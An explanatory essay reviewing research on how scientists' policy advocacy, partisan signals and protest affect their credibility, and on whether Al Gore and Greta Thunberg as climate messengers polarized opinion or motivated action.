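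They showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of a Dr. Dave Wilson, whom they had made up, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given about climate change. Some participants read that Wilson was a climate scientist, others that he was the chief meteorologist at a local television station. Each person saw one of six posts, chosen at random, as described by Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*:

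1. A recent finding, that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million.
2. Information about the risks and impacts of climate change.
3. The pros and cons of two policies for limiting climate change.
4. A call for action on climate change that named no policy.
5. A call to limit carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants.
6. A call to build more nuclear power plants.

Wilson lost credibility only when he called for nuclear plants, and even then he lost only a little, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. His posts did not lower trust in climate scientists as a group. Conservatives found him less credible than other participants did, whether or not he advocated anything, as one of Kotcher's co-authors reports in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*

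The nuclear result suggests that people object to particular policies more than to advocacy itself. Just over half of Americans opposed building nuclear plants in 2014, and Kotcher's team suspected that some participants thought Wilson was using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear power. Limits on carbon dioxide have much wider support, even among conservative Republicans.

The George Mason group tested this idea in a larger experiment in late 2015, reported in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). The group asked 2,453 Americans to read an opinion piece by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version he only described the dangers. In another he also asked for a mild law, such as one requiring restaurants to post signs about hand washing and flu. In the third he asked for a law that a pilot group had rated as more controversial,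 such as compulsory yearly flu shots.

Demanding compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, compared with the version that only gave information. Three other proposals raised it by 0.26 to 0.29 points: both laws on severe weather and the mild law on climate change. The remaining four, including the controversial climate law, made no clear difference. The researchers mislabeled the scale, numbering its eight buttons from 1 to 7, but every group saw the same scale, so the error should not have favored any version. The results fit the nuclear finding fairly well, though the controversial law on severe weather raised Wilson's credibility as much as the mild one.

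Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed Kotcher's findings but warned colleagues not to take them as "a green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

### Scientists with a visible party

Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) report a much less comfortable result in *Politicized Scientists*, a working paper dated December 2024. They first used a language model to classify tweets that 97,737 American academics posted between 2016 and 2022. About 44% of the academics had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of ordinary American Twitter users. The academics discussed climate action most.

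The researchers then asked 1,704 Americans to rate the credibility of five invented scientists on a scale from 0 to 10. They picked each scientist's gender, field, seniority and university at random. They added a Twitter biography and a real tweet, which together marked the scientist as neutral or as a moderate or strong Democrat or Republican. A second sample of 2,000 people gave almost identical results.

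The table shows how much lower or higher respondents rated each partisan scientist than the neutral one, in percent.

| Scientist's profile | All respondents | Democratic respondents | Republican respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11 | about the same | −26 |
| Moderate Democrat | −7 | about the same | −16 |
| Moderate Republican | −9 | −18 | +3 |
| Strong Republican | −39 | −60 | −12 |

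In a follow-up survey, the researchers told scientists that the public rated its trust in colleagues who kept their politics off social media at 7.2 out of 10. Against that baseline, a strong Democrat would score about 6.4 and a strong Republican about 4.4.

The 39% and the 11% don't show that the public generally punishes conservative scientists more. Most of the 39% comes from Democratic respondents, who rated the strong Republican 60% lower. The researchers also used a different tweet for each profile. They checked with 98 other people that readers could tell which party each tweet signaled, but the strong Republican's tweet may still have been more extreme than the strong Democrat's. Even Republicans marked the strong Republican down, which suggests that something in that profile put off people on both sides.

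The 128 scientists who answered the follow-up survey predicted that expressing political opinions on social media would reduce the public's trust in a scientist by 30%, but in the experiment the average loss across the four partisan profiles was 16.6%. Researchers who overestimate the loss this much probably keep quiet more often than they need to.

### Policy advocacy and party display

Kotcher's result is compatible with that of Alabrese and colleagues, although they present the two as a contrast. Policy advocacy is different from party display, meaning words or symbols that tell an audience which party the speaker supports. In Kotcher's experiment, Wilson asked for action on climate change and limits on coal plants and never mentioned a party, and participants rated all of his posts as more scientific than political. For their later experiment, Alabrese and colleagues chose biographies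 and tweets that would let readers recognize the scientist's party, which makes them party cues in Zaller's terms.

The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, which let researchers study a real case of a journal taking a partisan side. Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* describes an experiment, published in 2023, in which learning of the endorsement greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal. Those supporters also asked for fewer of its articles on how well vaccines worked, and their trust in scientists in general fell. Biden supporters trusted the journal slightly more, if at all. The endorsement therefore reduced trust among people *Nature* might have wanted to persuade about vaccines.

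One of Alabrese's results makes this distinction less clear. After the main task, respondents saw an economist's profile. When the economist posted about economic theory, Democrats and Republicans rated them about equally credible. When the economist posted new research on how government policies had harmed migrants' health, with no sign of a party, Republicans rated them 12% lower and Democrats 8.6% higher. Among Republicans, adding "proud patriot" to the economist's biography reduced that drop by about five points, and adding "advocate for equality" increased it by about five. For Republicans, the subject of the research mattered more than these mild political hints.

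A scientist can therefore lose credibility just by reporting findings on a subject that voters already associate with one party. Kotcher's experiment could not detect that loss, because even the most neutral of Wilson's posts was about climate change. Conservatives may have rated him lower because of the subject alone. Or they may trust scientists less in general. *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study that found lower trust among conservatives across many fields, including uncontroversial ones. The equal ratings for the economist who posted about theory count against that explanation, though they come from one profile in one discipline.

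The experiments also differ in ways other than advocacy and party. They were run about a decade apart, and the country became more polarized in between. Each of Kotcher's participants saw one post, while Alabrese's respondents saw five scientists in a row, which made the political differences hard to miss. Nobody has tested both kinds of message on the same people at the same time, so the distinction between policy and party is the most plausible explanation, but it isn't proven.

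### Marches and arrests

Hansen and some other climate scientists have not only recommended policies but also joined protests and been arrested. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) tested how people react to this by asking 2,856 Americans to read about a protest against oil and gas drilling. The protest was either a legal march or civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In some versions only ordinary citizens were involved, in others an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in others the scientist joined it. Participants found the scientist about as credible after joining as after endorsing, but the scientist's support had no effect on how they felt about drilling or the activists.

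That experiment did not include a scientist who stayed out of the protest, so it could not measure how taking part affects a scientist's credibility. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, where each participant read about one scientist who was an activist and one who was not. In the first study, with 491 Americans, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave lectures and talked to the media. Participants considered the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but the activist's message persuaded them just as well. In the second, with 636 Americans, police had arrested the activist for helping to block a train carrying fossil gas or plastic goods. Participants again rated the activist less favorably than a scientist who only taught and did research,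 and this time they also trusted the activist's whole field less.

These losses of credibility were small. The first study's effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, which Kotcher's team would probably have missed. With about 200 readers for each post, they had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was nearly twice as large. Their result is therefore best read as ruling out a large loss of credibility from most kinds of policy advocacy, but not a small one.

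The wording of the first study also makes it unclear what participants disliked. The activist said their research was "closely aligned to my personal passions and my politics", while the other scientist claimed to speak as "a neutral expert". Participants may have objected to that admission rather than to the rallies. The second study left out those lines and found only a small negative effect, even though it compared an arrest with ordinary teaching, about the largest contrast available.

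Real protests are harder to separate from party politics. The March for Science took place in April 2017, three months into Donald Trump's presidency. Beforehand, Kotcher's co-author warned that people might see it as a protest against Trump or Republicans. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey taken just before and after the march, which found that liberals had become more positive about scientists and conservatives more negative. The vignette experiments might miss this split because their participants don't hear reporters or politicians say which side the scientist is on.

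### What citizens want from scientists

Most people say they welcome scientists' involvement when pollsters ask them directly. *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy* (Cologna, Knutti and colleagues, 2020) surveyed about 900 people in Germany and the United States. According to a co-author writing in Scientific American, 70% of the Germans and 74% of the Americans wanted climate scientists to advocate for climate policies, and most respondents in both countries wanted scientists to be more politically engaged. American climate scientists were more cautious than the public, with 59% saying they should advocate.

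Support fell slightly as the policies became more specific. Cologna's team also told respondents about a fictional Professor Jones, and his open support for a particular policy did not change how trustworthy they found him, according to passages quoted in *Out With the Old Deniers, In With The New Scientists*, a post on the left-wing blog Daily Kos. This agrees with Kotcher's result for most of Wilson's posts.

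Other surveys found less support. In one that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 51% of Americans agreed that scientists should take an active role in public policy debates, including 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans. In another, four in ten Americans said scientists should concentrate on establishing facts. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions, because Cologna's team asked about climate policy and the others about policy debates in general. The partisan gap matters more for a spokesperson, because the people most willing to hear scientists argue for policies are mostly Democrats, who already worry about climate change, and the people a campaign would need to win over are the least willing.

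Some ethicists would rather scientists stayed out of politics. *Science Shouldn't Be Political* (2026) argues that they should take part only in the rare cases where science gains more from their involvement than it loses in public trust. The test is reasonable but leaves out what society may gain when scientists help to pass a law, such as a ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Applying it also requires an estimate of the lost trust. Experiments so far suggest that the loss would be close to zero when a climate scientist backs a popular measure, but substantial when a scientist displays a party affiliation, mostly among the other side's voters.

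### Fame, repetition and opponents

Like most survey experiments, Kotcher's and Alabrese's did not test a speaker people already knew. Fame could protect a scientist whose record people respect, or it could make even a neutral statement sound partisan. Wilson also fit the stereotype of a scientist as an older white man, and Kotcher's co-author thought women and nonwhite scientists might have less freedom to advocate.

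The experiments did not test the effect of repeated advocacy either. A slight loss of credibility could grow with each appearance, or people could get used to an outspoken scientist and stop minding.

The most important difference between Kotcher's experiment and Schneider's situation may be that Wilson had no opponents. Participants read Wilson's own words in a post he could frame as he liked. Many people knew Schneider's words only in versions that his critics had shortened or, in Simon's case, partly invented. An experiment closer to Schneider's situation would show some participants the scientist's full statement and others the same statement after a hostile editor had cut it.

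Scientists who take sides can also lose the respect of their colleagues, which a survey of the public does not measure. *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, treats this as a separate worry, because other scientists may doubt that an advocate can still do objective research.

Researchers have had little success raising trust where it is low. The study that Dolan reports tried several short messages designed to increase conservatives' trust in scientists, and none worked. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026) describes a plan for a larger experiment on Americans. A megastudy tests many treatments on one large sample, with the same control group and outcome measures, so researchers can compare the treatments directly. Kotcher's and Alabrese's results are harder to compare because they come from different designs.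 With help from 13 expert advisers, the organizers chose 20 written messages from 107 that other researchers had submitted. They published the plan in April 2026, before they had any results.

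## Al Gore, the politician who became the messenger

Al Gore could not keep his party politics private the way a scientist can. By the time he became the best-known public face of climate change, he had served eight years as Bill Clinton's vice president and run for president as a Democrat, so almost every American voter knew which party he belonged to.

Gore learned about rising carbon dioxide as a student at Harvard, from the oceanographer Roger Revelle. In the early 1980s, as a young congressman from Tennessee, he organized House hearings on the greenhouse effect and called Revelle as a witness. He moved to the Senate in 1985, and at a hearing there in 1989 he got James Hansen to explain how his testimony had been edited. In 1992 he published a book, *Earth in the Balance*, and became Bill Clinton's running mate. President George H. W. Bush mocked him during that campaign as "Ozone Man".

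Republican leaders were therefore already treating the environment as Gore's personal cause in 1992. But in 1998, after he had been vice president for five years, Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to tell Gallup that the effects of warming had begun. Gore's advocacy alone had not been enough to divide voters by party on that question.

### The Kyoto campaign of 1997

In the fall of 1997 the Clinton administration was preparing to sign the Kyoto Protocol. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 that July against any treaty that set no limits for developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The administration began making its case to the public on 6 October with a televised White House conference. Clinton and Gore argued that warming was a real threat, many prominent Republicans and conservatives expressed doubt, and business and advocacy groups bought advertisements. Newspapers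 ran 519 stories on global warming in the last three months of the year, up from 214 in the previous three, and television stories rose from 12 to 224.

Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, measured the results with two telephone surveys that asked the same questions. They interviewed 688 adults just before the White House conference and a different 725 after the Kyoto meeting. Nationally, opinion hardly moved. The share who thought the world had been warming went from 77% to 79%, and the share who expected climate change to be a very or extremely serious national problem went from 33% to 32%. The share willing to pay higher utility bills to reduce pollution fell from 77% to 72%.

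The campaign did get people's attention. The share who had thought about global warming at least a moderate amount rose from 54% to 65%. The share who called it extremely important to them personally rose from 9% to 11%, an increase of more than five million people by the researchers' estimate. They considered this the campaign's real success because people who care that much are the ones who write to politicians and give money.

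Strong supporters of the two parties, however, moved apart. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement before and after the campaign.

| Statement | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world has been warming | 73 → 87 | 68 → 69 | 5 → 18 |
| The world will warm in the future | 75 → 77 | 66 → 55 | 9 → 22 |
| Government should limit air pollution by business | 88 → 94 | 84 → 80 | 4 → 14 |
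| Countries that get US aid should have to cut pollution | 74 → 84 | 67 → 70 | 7 → 14 |

Krosnick and colleagues describe this as Democrats moving toward the administration and Republicans moving away from it. Democrats moved toward it on all four questions, but strong Republicans moved away on only two, and by a large amount only on future warming. Democrats accounted for the whole increase in the gap on whether the world had already warmed. A survey of 700 people probably includes only about a hundred strong Republicans, so chance could shift any one of these figures by several points. However, the gap widened on every question, which is harder to attribute to chance.

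*American Opinion on Global Warming*, the same researchers' summary in Resources, attributes most of the change to people who said they knew little or nothing about the subject. Among them, the gap on past warming grew from 1 point to 20, compared with 9 to 11 among those who said they knew at least a moderate amount. These groups are smaller still, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Perhaps people who already had an opinion kept it, and people without one looked to a politician they trusted.

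The surveys cannot isolate Gore's influence, because Clinton was making the same case and the researchers did not ask what respondents thought of either man. The partisan gap may also have been temporary or limited to each party's strongest supporters, since Gallup found none among ordinary Democrats and Republicans in 1998. The United States signed the protocol that November. *Conservative Movement's Impact on Climate Change Policy* cites polls from that year showing that a strong majority wanted the Senate to ratify it, but Clinton never submitted it for a vote.

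### Conservatives who followed the news

*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, by the political scientist Michael Tesler (2017), compared conservatives' doubts about two subjects on which scientists agree. If conservatives doubted climate science because they distrusted scientists in general, those who followed the news closely should have been no more skeptical than those who ignored it. Tesler found that this was true of evolution but not of climate change. Conservatives' exposure to political news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about warming.

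Tesler also looked at the 1990s, before the media depicted climate change as a partisan issue, and found that politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe what scientists said about global warming. Conservative principles alone do not easily explain the rejection of climate science, because those principles did not change much in the following decade, while the messages from political leaders did.

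Tesler's comparison with other countries supports this. The United States was the only one where greater interest in politics was associated with more skepticism about man-made warming among conservatives and more belief in it among liberals. In a national survey experiment, he also found signs that Americans would doubt man-made warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it. Growing agreement in Congress about evolution would not reduce doubt about evolution in the same way.

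Krosnick's least informed respondents changed their views most, while Tesler's skeptics were the conservatives who paid most attention. Timing may explain the difference. In 1997 the party cues were new and reached many people who had no opinion yet. After years of repetition, those who followed politics had absorbed many more of them. Guber likewise concluded from the Gallup polls that voters sorted themselves by party only as they became familiar with the cues. The results may also differ partly because Krosnick asked people to rate their own knowledge, while Tesler studied exposure to news.

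Tesler's results are strong evidence that leaders shaped conservative opinion, but they do not show that Gore was the leader who did it. The experiment tested the influence of Republicans.

### The film and its viewers

After losing the 2000 presidential election, Gore toured with a slide show about climate change. The director Davis Guggenheim turned it into the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, which opened across the United States on 2 June 2006. The film played in more than a thousand cinemas, earned over $20 million in its first two months and won an Academy Award. In 2007 Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The Nobel committee called him "the single individual who has done the most" to spread understanding of what governments and people needed to do.

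Gore tried to keep the film out of party politics, telling interviewers that climate change was a moral issue and not a political one. The climate scientist Eric Steig, who saw a preview in Seattle, called it "decidedly non-partisan in its outlook", apart from a few subtle references to the Bush administration (Steig 2006, *Al Gore's movie*). But Gore also praised the states and cities that had adopted Kyoto's targets, and wanted more regulation. A 2006 post on Big Think predicted that the moral argument would appeal to people who would never see the film, but that those who did see it would mostly be Democrats and people who were already worried.

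In *The Al Gore Effect*, the economist Grant Jacobsen (2011) tested whether the film changed what people did. He used records of 12,902 purchases from March 2006 to March 2008 at Carbonfund, a nonprofit that sells carbon offsets. An offset funds a project, such as planting trees or building renewable power, that is supposed to cancel out some of the buyer's emissions. Jacobsen also had a list of the 1,389 zip codes where the film had played, and he compared purchases in zip codes within ten miles of a showing with purchases farther away. The two groups followed similar trends before and after the film's run, so he could attribute a temporary difference during the run to the film.

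In June and July 2006, offset purchases near the cinemas rose about 50% relative to purchases elsewhere. Most of Jacobsen's statistical models put the increase between 40% and 63%, and it was generally larger closer to a cinema. The effect was weaker in August and September and close to zero by October. Carbonfund's offsets usually covered one year, so buyers who wanted to continue would have paid again in the summer of 2007, but Jacobsen found no second rise. Carbonfund had not specifically reminded its customers that their year was up, which may explain part of the drop.

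The film led to about 182 extra purchases from Carbonfund, worth $16,150. Jacobsen assumed all other sellers had seen the same percentage increase and estimated a national effect of 117,000 tons of carbon dioxide, roughly what 5,500 American households emit in a year. He considered this effect very small unless the purchases were a sign of a wider change in opinion and behavior.

Jacobsen also checked whether the film worked only in liberal places, where the distributor had been more likely to show it. Purchases rose somewhat more in conservative areas, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that the film worked in Republican counties too, but the buyers there may have been local Democrats, so it does not show that Republicans changed their minds. The method leaves out most of Gore's effect as a public face, because his television interviews reached people whether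 or not they lived near a cinema showing the film. The comparison measures only the effect of being able to see the film easily.

Studies of viewers show a similar pattern of quick but short-lived change. Nolan's *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010) reports two studies, one of moviegoers and one of students. After watching the film, people knew more about the causes of warming, were more concerned about the environment and were more willing to reduce their emissions. A month later, the students' willingness had not necessarily led to action. The Conversation's *Ten years on how Al Gore's An Inconvenient Truth made its mark* describes a British experiment in which people who watched selected clips from Gore's film felt more able and more motivated to change their way of life. Howell surveyed British viewers of another climate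 film and found that increases in concern and motivation had disappeared 10 to 14 weeks later, though some viewers had changed their habits. Those viewers were also far more worried about the climate than the general public before seeing the film.

National polls give a mixed picture. Pew found that the share of Americans who believed human activity was warming the Earth rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006, while the film was playing. Jacobsen thought the film had plausibly caused some of that rise. But Gallup found that the share blaming human activity was 58% in March 2006 and the same two years later. The pollsters asked different questions, but the figures suggest that any national increase was temporary.

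As the film's narrator, Gore also became a target. The day after the Academy Awards, a Tennessee think tank attacked the energy use of his house. Easterbrook (2007), in *Al Gore's Outsourcing Solution*, reported that it used 20 times as much electricity and natural gas as the national average, to the delight of many skeptics. Gore's energy use has no bearing on whether the planet is warming, but the film had ended by asking viewers to adjust their thermostats and turn off appliances, so anyone who disliked its message could easily criticize his own habits.

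### The dispute over the film

In April 2014 Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger argued in The New York Times that Gore's film had helped to divide the parties on climate. They had founded the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors technological solutions such as nuclear power. Joseph Romm, who edited the blog Climate Progress at the liberal Center for American Progress, disagreed. The institute replied with *How "An Inconvenient Truth" Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014). The account of Romm's position here comes from that reply, which may not present his case at its strongest.

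The institute relied mainly on the growth of the partisan gap between 2006 and 2008. In Gallup's polls, the gap in who worried a great deal or a fair amount about warming grew from 24 points to 35, and the gap on whether human activity was the main cause grew from 36 to 41. In Pew's polls, the gaps on whether humans were causing warming and whether it was a very serious problem each grew by 5 points.

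Romm answered with a chart that compared liberals with conservatives instead of Democrats with Republicans. It showed the two ideological groups moving apart before the film. The institute accepted the chart but argued that party leaders had divided earlier and that ordinary voters had followed.

In Gallup's earlier figures, the partisan gap on whether humans cause warming grew from 20 points in 2001 to 36 in 2006, or about three points a year, before the film came out. Over the next two years it grew by two and a half points a year. If the figures are comparable, the film did not speed up polarization on that question. The 11-point jump on worry fits the institute's argument better, but those years also included a change of control in Congress and the start of a presidential campaign. Later polls are even harder to interpret. *Apocalypse Fatigue* (Common Dreams, 2009) reports that Andrew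 Kohut of Pew attributed the 2009 fall in belief in warming mainly to the economy.

Both sides also cited researchers. Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale said his team had studied the film's impact and that it put off at least as many people as it engaged, because those people already disliked Gore. He said that when the people most dismissive of climate change think of the subject, they "think of Al Gore, feel intense dislike, and thus disregard his message". Robert Brulle and Aaron McCright, two sociologists who study climate politics, disagreed: "No reputable researcher would claim that Al Gore contributed to partisanship on climate."

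Leiserowitz's observation is good evidence that many skeptics think of Gore when they reject climate change, but weaker evidence that he made them skeptics. People who disliked Gore before 2006 were mostly conservatives, who were also hearing other messages that pushed them toward doubt. Some might name him as the reason for a view they would have held anyway.

A critic, Paul Thacker, accused the institute of contradicting itself, because it had also said that the film did little to make the issue more important to the public. The two claims are compatible because a national average can stay the same while the parties move in opposite directions, as happened in 1997.

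### Cues from Democrats

Political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula offered the most detailed evidence that cues from Democratic leaders provoked a backlash among Republican voters. In *Party Cues in the News* (2020), they combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism for each year from 1986 to 2014 and each quarter from 2001 to 2014. They then used software to analyze news coverage from the same years and tested which kinds of message rose and fell with skepticism. Cues from party leaders did, especially those from Democrats, and the pattern held among Republican voters.

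Gore dominated those cues in the years around his film. In an earlier article for The Conversation, the two researchers counted how often he appeared in news stories about climate change.

| Outlet | Stories featuring Gore, 2006 | Stories featuring Gore, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 48% | 57% |
| Network television | 16% | 23% |
| Highest-circulation newspapers | 13% | 17% |

Senator Jim Inhofe, a leading Republican opponent of climate science, appeared in none of Fox's climate stories in 2006 and 1% of them in 2007. Across the outlets, Democrats appeared more often than Republicans and always argued for action. Until Barack Obama's presidency, Republican messages had no clear direction, and only a small fraction explicitly denied the scientific consensus. Republicans looking for guidance therefore got a clearer message from Democrats than from their own party.

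Republican viewers may also have taken some of their cue from conservative hosts and guests who used Gore to tell them which side they were on. The Fox figures count a story that ridicules Gore the same as one that lets him explain the science. Fox also chose to mention him in about half its climate coverage, while most newspaper and network stories did not mention him.

Because other things were changing in the same years, Merkley and Stecula also ran a survey experiment on about 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They took the experiment and the polls as evidence that out-group cues are important in shaping opinion on climate change. The experiment strengthens the causal reading of the polls, though it has the usual limits of survey experiments.

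The more recent *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) found that party cues in everyday reporting barely changed most people's policy views, which suggests that any single news story has little effect. If this holds for climate change, Democratic cues may have either built up Republican skepticism only through long repetition or had less influence than the match between polls and coverage implies.

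### Organized denial

Brulle (2018), in *30 Years Ago Global Warming Became Front-Page News*, attributes the partisan divide to the actions of companies and foundations, and describes a well-financed campaign to make the science look uncertain. In 1989 fossil fuel companies, utilities and car makers formed the Global Climate Coalition, which granted that the world was warming but claimed the cause might be natural. In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute, Exxon, Chevron, the utility Southern Company and several conservative think tanks started a public relations campaign to make recognition of the uncertainties in climate science "part of the 'conventional wisdom'". ExxonMobil reportedly kept funding skeptical think tanks until 2006.

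The timing supports this explanation, since the campaign began years before the partisan gap opened and long before Gore's film. There are also documents that state the campaign's intention, and nobody has similar evidence for the idea that Gore polarized voters. But the campaign's effect on voters has not been measured. In 2017 the political scientists Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin noted that researchers had not found a direct causal link between skepticism campaigns and individual attitudes.

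Nisbet (2011), in *Public Opinion and Political Participation*, suggested that the denial movement perhaps mattered less than other factors, including cues from partisan figures such as Gore. The small share of Republican messages that openly denied the science fits that view. But think tanks can also brief politicians, supply talk radio and support sympathetic candidates, and a count of stories in major newspapers and on television would miss most of that. The organized campaign and the party cues may therefore have been two stages of one process, in which industry groups influenced Republican leaders, who then influenced voters.

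### Republican leaders

For a time, many Republican leaders did not oppose Gore. In 2008 John McCain ran for president with a plan to cap greenhouse gas emissions. That year Gore's organization paid for an advertisement in which Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, called for action on the climate. In 2009 the House passed a cap on emissions by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favor, but the Senate never voted on it. By 2011 Gingrich was calling the advertisement one of the dumbest things he had done.

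The best causal evidence on Republican leaders comes from elections for governor. Meyer (2018), in *Political Parties and Climate Change Skepticism*, compared states where a Republican barely won with states where one barely lost. Which party wins a very close race is almost a matter of chance, so the two groups of states should otherwise be similar. He matched the results with national surveys from 2008 to 2015 that asked whether there was solid evidence of global warming.

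In states where a Republican narrowly won the governorship, Republican residents were about 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to believe in global warming than Republicans in states where a Democrat narrowly won. The effect was not significant among Democrats or in the population as a whole. Meyer thinks the governors' positions explain the difference. He cites a 2014 count that listed 15 of the 29 Republican governors, and no Democratic governors, as openly denying climate science.

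Meyer's result counts against a strong version of the backlash argument. If Democratic advocacy were the main thing pushing Republicans into doubt, Republicans would have been more skeptical under Democratic governors than under Republican ones, but they were less skeptical. In this setting, voters followed their own party's leader more than they reacted against the other party's. But governors are not national celebrities, and few have been as closely identified with climate change as Gore. The surveys also began two years after his film, when many voters had probably already taken a side.

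### Dislike of the remedies

People may also doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. The Breakthrough Institute describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues gave people one of several articles before asking them about climate science. Those who read that the answer was to regulate carbon were more divided than those who read an unrelated article. Those who read about nuclear energy or geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) were less divided. The institute has promoted technological solutions for years, so it had a reason to emphasize this result, but the result came from a controlled experiment.

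This gives Gore a different kind of responsibility, because his support for Kyoto and for regulation may have put Republicans off, and a Republican messenger would have had trouble selling those policies too. But dislike of regulation cannot be the whole explanation. In the fall of 1997, 84% of strong Republicans said the government should limit air pollution by businesses. The question was about air pollution in general, and a cap on carbon dioxide would raise energy prices for everyone, but conservative voters were not hostile to environmental regulation as such.

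### Cause or carrier

Two claims about Gore are easy to confuse. The first is that he caused the partisan split, so the gap would have been clearly smaller if he had stayed out of the debate or if somebody else had led it. The second is that Democratic leaders in general gave voters a party cue by marking climate action as their party's position, and most voters noticed it through Gore.

The data support the second claim. Gore appeared in climate change news far more than any Republican opponent, Democratic cues rose and fell with Republican skepticism, and people who reject the issue still associate it with him. But Merkley and Stecula measured cues from Democratic leaders as a group, and neither they nor Krosnick and Tesler compared Gore with another Democrat. Their work therefore doesn't show what difference it made that the messenger was Gore.

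Some evidence counts against the first claim. Gore was a nationally known Democratic environmentalist for at least six years before any partisan gap appeared on whether warming had begun, and the gap on its cause was already growing quickly before his film. Many other Democrats could also have linked climate policy to their party. Obama campaigned on it in 2008 and pressed Congress for a climate law in 2009, so Republican voters would have known which party wanted the law even if Gore had retired in 2001.

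*A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, from AI Impacts, gives more weight to individuals. It notes that environmentalism is more partisan in the United States now than in other countries or in the United States of the 1980s, and concludes that the choices of particular decision makers explain more than broad structural causes do. That is a good argument that the split was not inevitable. But oil executives, Republican leaders and conservative broadcasters were making choices too, and the argument does not show that Gore's mattered most. His film also reached countries where no such split followed, such as Germany, whose environment minister gave 6,000 copies to schools. Voters in those countries were generally not choosing for or against Gore's party.

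Gore may still have hastened or sharpened the partisan division over warming, especially in how much people worried. An experiment could test part of this by giving Republicans the same message from Gore, from a less famous Democrat and from a scientist with no known party. If Gore were less persuasive than the other Democrat, his own reputation would be part of the problem. But participants would have had two decades to form opinions about Gore and warming, so even a clear result would not show what an unfamiliar messenger could have achieved in 2006.

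## Greta Thunberg and the school strikes

Greta Thunberg had none of Al Gore's political history when she became a public face of climate change. In August 2018, aged 15, she sat down alone outside the Swedish parliament with a sign announcing a school strike for the climate. Pupils in other countries copied her, mostly on Fridays, and their movement became known as Fridays for Future.

Germany had its first strikes late that year. By the end of January 2019, about 50,000 people had joined them in some 50 places, according to *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2024). Thunberg attended rallies in Berlin and Hamburg that March. On 15 March, the first global strike day, an estimated 300,000 people took part in Germany and more than a million worldwide, the latter figure according to *From Streets to Ballots*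 (Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha, 2024). A later day of action in 2019 drew more than six million, according to *Five years of Fridays for Future* (Siebler, Schmidt and colleagues). Over the same year, the share of Germans who named the environment as one of the country's most pressing political issues rose from around 10% to almost 60%.

### A speaker too young to vote

Thunberg spoke as a moral witness, not as an expert or politician. She told politicians to listen to the scientists and demanded that adults "act as if our house is on fire".

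Her age made that demand harder to dismiss. As Fabel and colleagues point out, today's adults would have to pay for cutting emissions, while much of the benefit would go to children, who can't vote or hold office. Skipping school is one of the few ways pupils can put pressure on anyone, and parents and teachers are the first to notice.

Thunberg also had no voting record, no party and no forecasts that could turn out wrong, so her opponents attacked her personally. In 2019 the British television presenter Piers Morgan and President Donald Trump both mocked her. Trump told her to work on her anger management after *Time* magazine named her Person of the Year, and his ridicule was a party cue for Republicans. In *The Greta Thunberg Effect*, Sabherwal, Ballew and colleagues (2021) suspect that many Americans saw her as left-wing because she wanted radical cuts in emissions and because prominent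 American politicians describe Sweden, her home country, as socialist.

Thunberg's fame made the young outsider a familiar kind of campaigner, and Sneha Revanur, a young American who campaigns on AI, has since been called "the Greta Thunberg of AI".

### Familiarity with Thunberg and willingness to act

Sabherwal and colleagues wanted to know whether Thunberg made Americans more willing to act on climate change. They used a national survey of 1,303 adults from November 2019, which asked about three things:

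- how familiar people were with Thunberg, from "not at all" to "extremely"
- how likely "people like you, working together" were to affect what governments and companies do about global warming
- how likely they were to take each of 13 actions, such as attending a rally or voting for a candidate because of the candidate's position on warming, if someone they liked and respected asked them to

The second question measures collective efficacy, the belief that people like oneself, acting together, can change what governments and companies do.

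Holding age and political ideology constant, each additional point of familiarity with Thunberg on a five-point scale was associated with 0.11 more points of collective efficacy and 0.15 more points of intention to act, also on five-point scales. Someone extremely familiar with her would therefore score about 0.6 points higher on intentions than someone not familiar with her at all, a moderate difference of about half a standard deviation. In the researchers' statistical model, collective efficacy accounted for nearly half of the link between familiarity and intentions.

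The researchers had expected the link to be stronger among younger adults, but age made no difference. The survey left out people under 18, who had the most in common with Thunberg.

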